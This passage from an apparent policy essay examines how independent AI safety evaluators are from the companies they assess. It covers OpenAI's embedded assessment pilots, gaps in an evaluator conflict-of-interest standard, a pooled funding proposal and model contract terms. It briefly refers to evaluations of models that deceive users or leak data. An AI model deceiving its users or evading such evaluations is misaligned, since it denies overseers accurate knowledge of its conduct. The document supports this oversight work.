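| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their weights, and the authority to examine any decision | Sophisticated deception, and weaknesses that the whole industry shares |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus inspections at short notice and checks on the hardware | Little of importance, if the methods work |

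In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 the highest level anyone had achieved and expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-year. The two highest levels needed more research.

The levels would stop a company from presenting a three-week test as a full investigation. But the rules on independence also get stricter with each level, which seems backwards, because the auditors who rely most on the company's word have the least protection against wanting to please it. At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value and need only disclose their conflicts of interest. Cooling-off periods, limits on how much an auditor can depend on one client, and published terms start at AAL-2. These safeguards are fairly cheap compared with months of staff interviews, so there is little reason not to require them at every level.

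The office-agent track could run without most of this access. Its coordinators would need a developer's help only to find out why an agent leaks or whether next month's version will be worse.

### What evaluators got from OpenAI

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators access like an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors.

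The non-profit lab Transluce has published its terms. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. The terms can be compared with the conditions in the open letter:

| Question | AI Evaluator Forum's condition | Transluce's agreement |
|---|---|---|
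| Selection | No evaluator that an AI company owns or governs | OpenAI has to approve each member of the embedded team |
| Payment | No reward that depends on the findings, and funding that survives a bad result | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Access | The same systems, data and tools as senior staff who do similar work | A handful of models and selected documents, with OpenAI deciding on further requests |
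| Report | Public release, after redactions to protect listed interests such as privacy and security | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce finds in December that such a model deceives its users, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will read about it but the public won't. But Transluce can publish every request for access that OpenAI refused and explain how the refusals affected its conclusions. This right is valuable because it gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse.

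Apollo negotiated a similar right to describe its limits (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the other terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects staff from misquotation but also gives OpenAI some control over what its employees can reveal. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so.

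Goodfire's assignment, by contrast, is to study the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, which seems fair. The Frontier Model Forum counts extra help for a developer's own team as a kind of third-party assessment, which it calls "supplementation". Such help may well make models safer, but it isn't an independent check.

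Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it. Both points are right. The programme falls short because a company that gives access voluntarily can decide how much to give.

### Gaps in the evaluators' own standard

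Evaluators have also written a standard, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, for judging their own independence, access and transparency. METR (2025) reports that its staff contributed to it. An evaluator fills in a checklist and publishes it with the results, as Transluce plans to do for its pilot.

The standard requires that the company under test has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, and the checklist asks whether anyone on the team currently works for the company or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps:

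- The question about jobs covers only current ones. An evaluator who left the company last month, or has an offer from it, can answer no. The scientific journal PNAS asks about the previous 48 months.
- The rule on control names only the company under test. A rival could control the evaluator without breaking it, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares that the rival owned.
- A company can influence an evaluator through the prospect of future access, and the standard has no remedy for this.

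Bak-Coleman reports that one member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while the team was assessing the company. The checklist recorded, accurately, that nobody on the team worked at Anthropic, which shows that the question was too narrow. Bak-Coleman's source for the job discussions is METR's own disclosures page, so METR doesn't seem to have hidden them. Bak-Coleman also points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and that Goodfire is now an assessor for Anthropic's rival OpenAI. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

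None of this proves that a conflict changed a finding. The gaps are easy to close, because medicine has already dealt with them. When two American heart associations write treatment guidelines, they treat a tie to a competitor as relevant. A panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

### When consent is the price of access

An evaluator usually needs the developer's permission to see anything that customers can't, and the developer can withdraw that permission. The evaluator therefore depends on the company that may be hiding a problem for the access that would best help to find it. An evaluator that refuses special access avoids this dependence, but it has to judge the company only by what customers can see.

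An evaluator that depends on developers can criticise one of them and keep working in the industry. In May 2026, after Anthropic had given it access, METR (2026) published a review of part of the company's risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, for example, that a staff survey about the use of AI models was too small and its questions too coarse. By November, METR had published another assessment of Anthropic, and OpenAI had chosen METR for the embedded pilot. This case doesn't show how many other evaluators softened their findings, since a softened report looks much like a favourable one.

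Testing several companies at once may help. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. If one of them dropped out of the next round, readers would notice and ask why. A company that cancels a private contract with a single evaluator attracts much less attention.

A law could remove the need for the developer's consent. Future of Life Institute (2026) describes draft EU rules on the European Commission's powers to evaluate general-purpose AI models. The draft lists access to model weights, the computers that run the model, and everything the provider's own employees can use. The institute welcomes this partly because a clear list would reduce the risk of long legal battles. But only the Commission and the evaluators it appoints would have these powers. A university group testing office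 agents would still need permission, and the developer might be able to close even its ordinary customer accounts after a bad result. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith, which would help.

Secure enclaves like those in the double-blind pilot reduce what each side has to reveal, but the developer still has to approve everything before it runs.

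### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie want to end direct payments from a developer to its evaluator. They cite the energy company Enron as an example. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud.

In their plan, each company pays into a common fund in proportion to its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At a rate of 0.05%, a company that spends $19 billion would pay about $10 million a year, and one that spends $100 billion would pay $50 million. They compare these sums to the fees that large American companies pay their financial auditors. Even the smaller payment would cover the invented $132,000 bill for labelling 12,000 agent transcripts more than 70 times.

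An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. Evaluators would have to switch to evaluating a different company after a set period, as financial auditors of listed companies must in the UK. They would have a protected way to report interference.

The plan would make it much harder for a company to reward a friendly evaluator, but it has three weak points. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could convene the founding members and provide the initial funding, which would give the companies under test a large say in who runs the fund. Contributions would be voluntary unless a government required them, so a company could stop paying after a bad report. A company could also pay its full share and still refuse access. The fund would need board members whom the companies can't remove, several years of funding in advance, and a rule that contributors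 must give access to any evaluator the fund selects.

A drawback of rotation is that a new evaluator may need months to learn how a company's systems work. The fund could have the old and new evaluators overlap for one round, so that the new one learns what to look for and can check the old one's work.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators and protect their independence. The federation argues that safety claims about AI "still rely entirely" on companies' own tests or on vendors they select. This is exaggerated, because government institutes have chosen and tested agents themselves. An evaluator that criticised the proposed body could lose its accreditation and its income at once, so it would be safer to have different organisations handle accreditation and funding.

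### Contract terms a reader can check

Most evaluators will have to negotiate with developers for some time yet. A reader can judge an agent safety evaluator's independence much better if its contract is public and has terms like these:

1. Selection. A fund, a regulator or a group of customers chooses the evaluator. If the developer chooses, the evaluator names anyone it replaced. The developer can reject a member of staff only for a written reason about security or conflicts of interest, and the evaluator publishes the number of rejections.
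2. Payment. The developer pays a fixed fee into a third party's account before testing starts. The evaluator receives it whatever it finds. No developer provides more than 20% of the evaluator's yearly income, including consulting work and donations.
3. Computing. The contract sets a minimum budget, and the evaluator decides how to spend it.
4. Access. An appendix lists the models, records and staff that the evaluator can see, and for how long. The evaluator can publish every request that the developer refused.
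5. Conflicts. Each member of the team fills in a conflict-of-interest register that covers the developer and its competitors. Nobody on the team negotiates for a job at the developer during the test or takes one for a year afterwards.
6. Report. The evaluator writes it and decides when to publish, within limits agreed in advance. The developer has two weeks to point out factual errors and request redactions for listed reasons, such as customers' privacy. A person whom both sides accepted before the test settles disputes within ten days.
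7. Redactions. The evaluator marks each one and states whether the missing material affected its conclusions. METR included such a statement in its report on the four companies.
8. Early ending. The developer can stop the test only for a serious security breach or a breach of contract. The evaluator keeps the fee and can publish its results so far, along with the developer's reason.
9. Retaliation. The developer won't sue over honest findings or close the evaluator's ordinary customer accounts.

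Under the 20% limit, an evaluator funded only by developers needs at least five of them, and if it has exactly five, they must all pay the same amount. A small evaluator would probably need a grant or a public contract to comply, which is another argument for a pooled fund.

Companies will resist some of these terms for good reasons. They may need longer than two weeks to fix a security flaw before criminals read about it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before the findings are published. The contract can allow a delay in publishing the details of an attack, but not in publishing the leak rate.

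Judged by its published terms, Transluce's pilot does well on payment and on disclosing refusals. It does badly on access, which OpenAI controls, and on reporting, because Transluce can't publish what it learns about internal models. A reader could reasonably trust a problem that Transluce reports in a released model, but shouldn't take a report of no problems as evidence about OpenAI's internal models.
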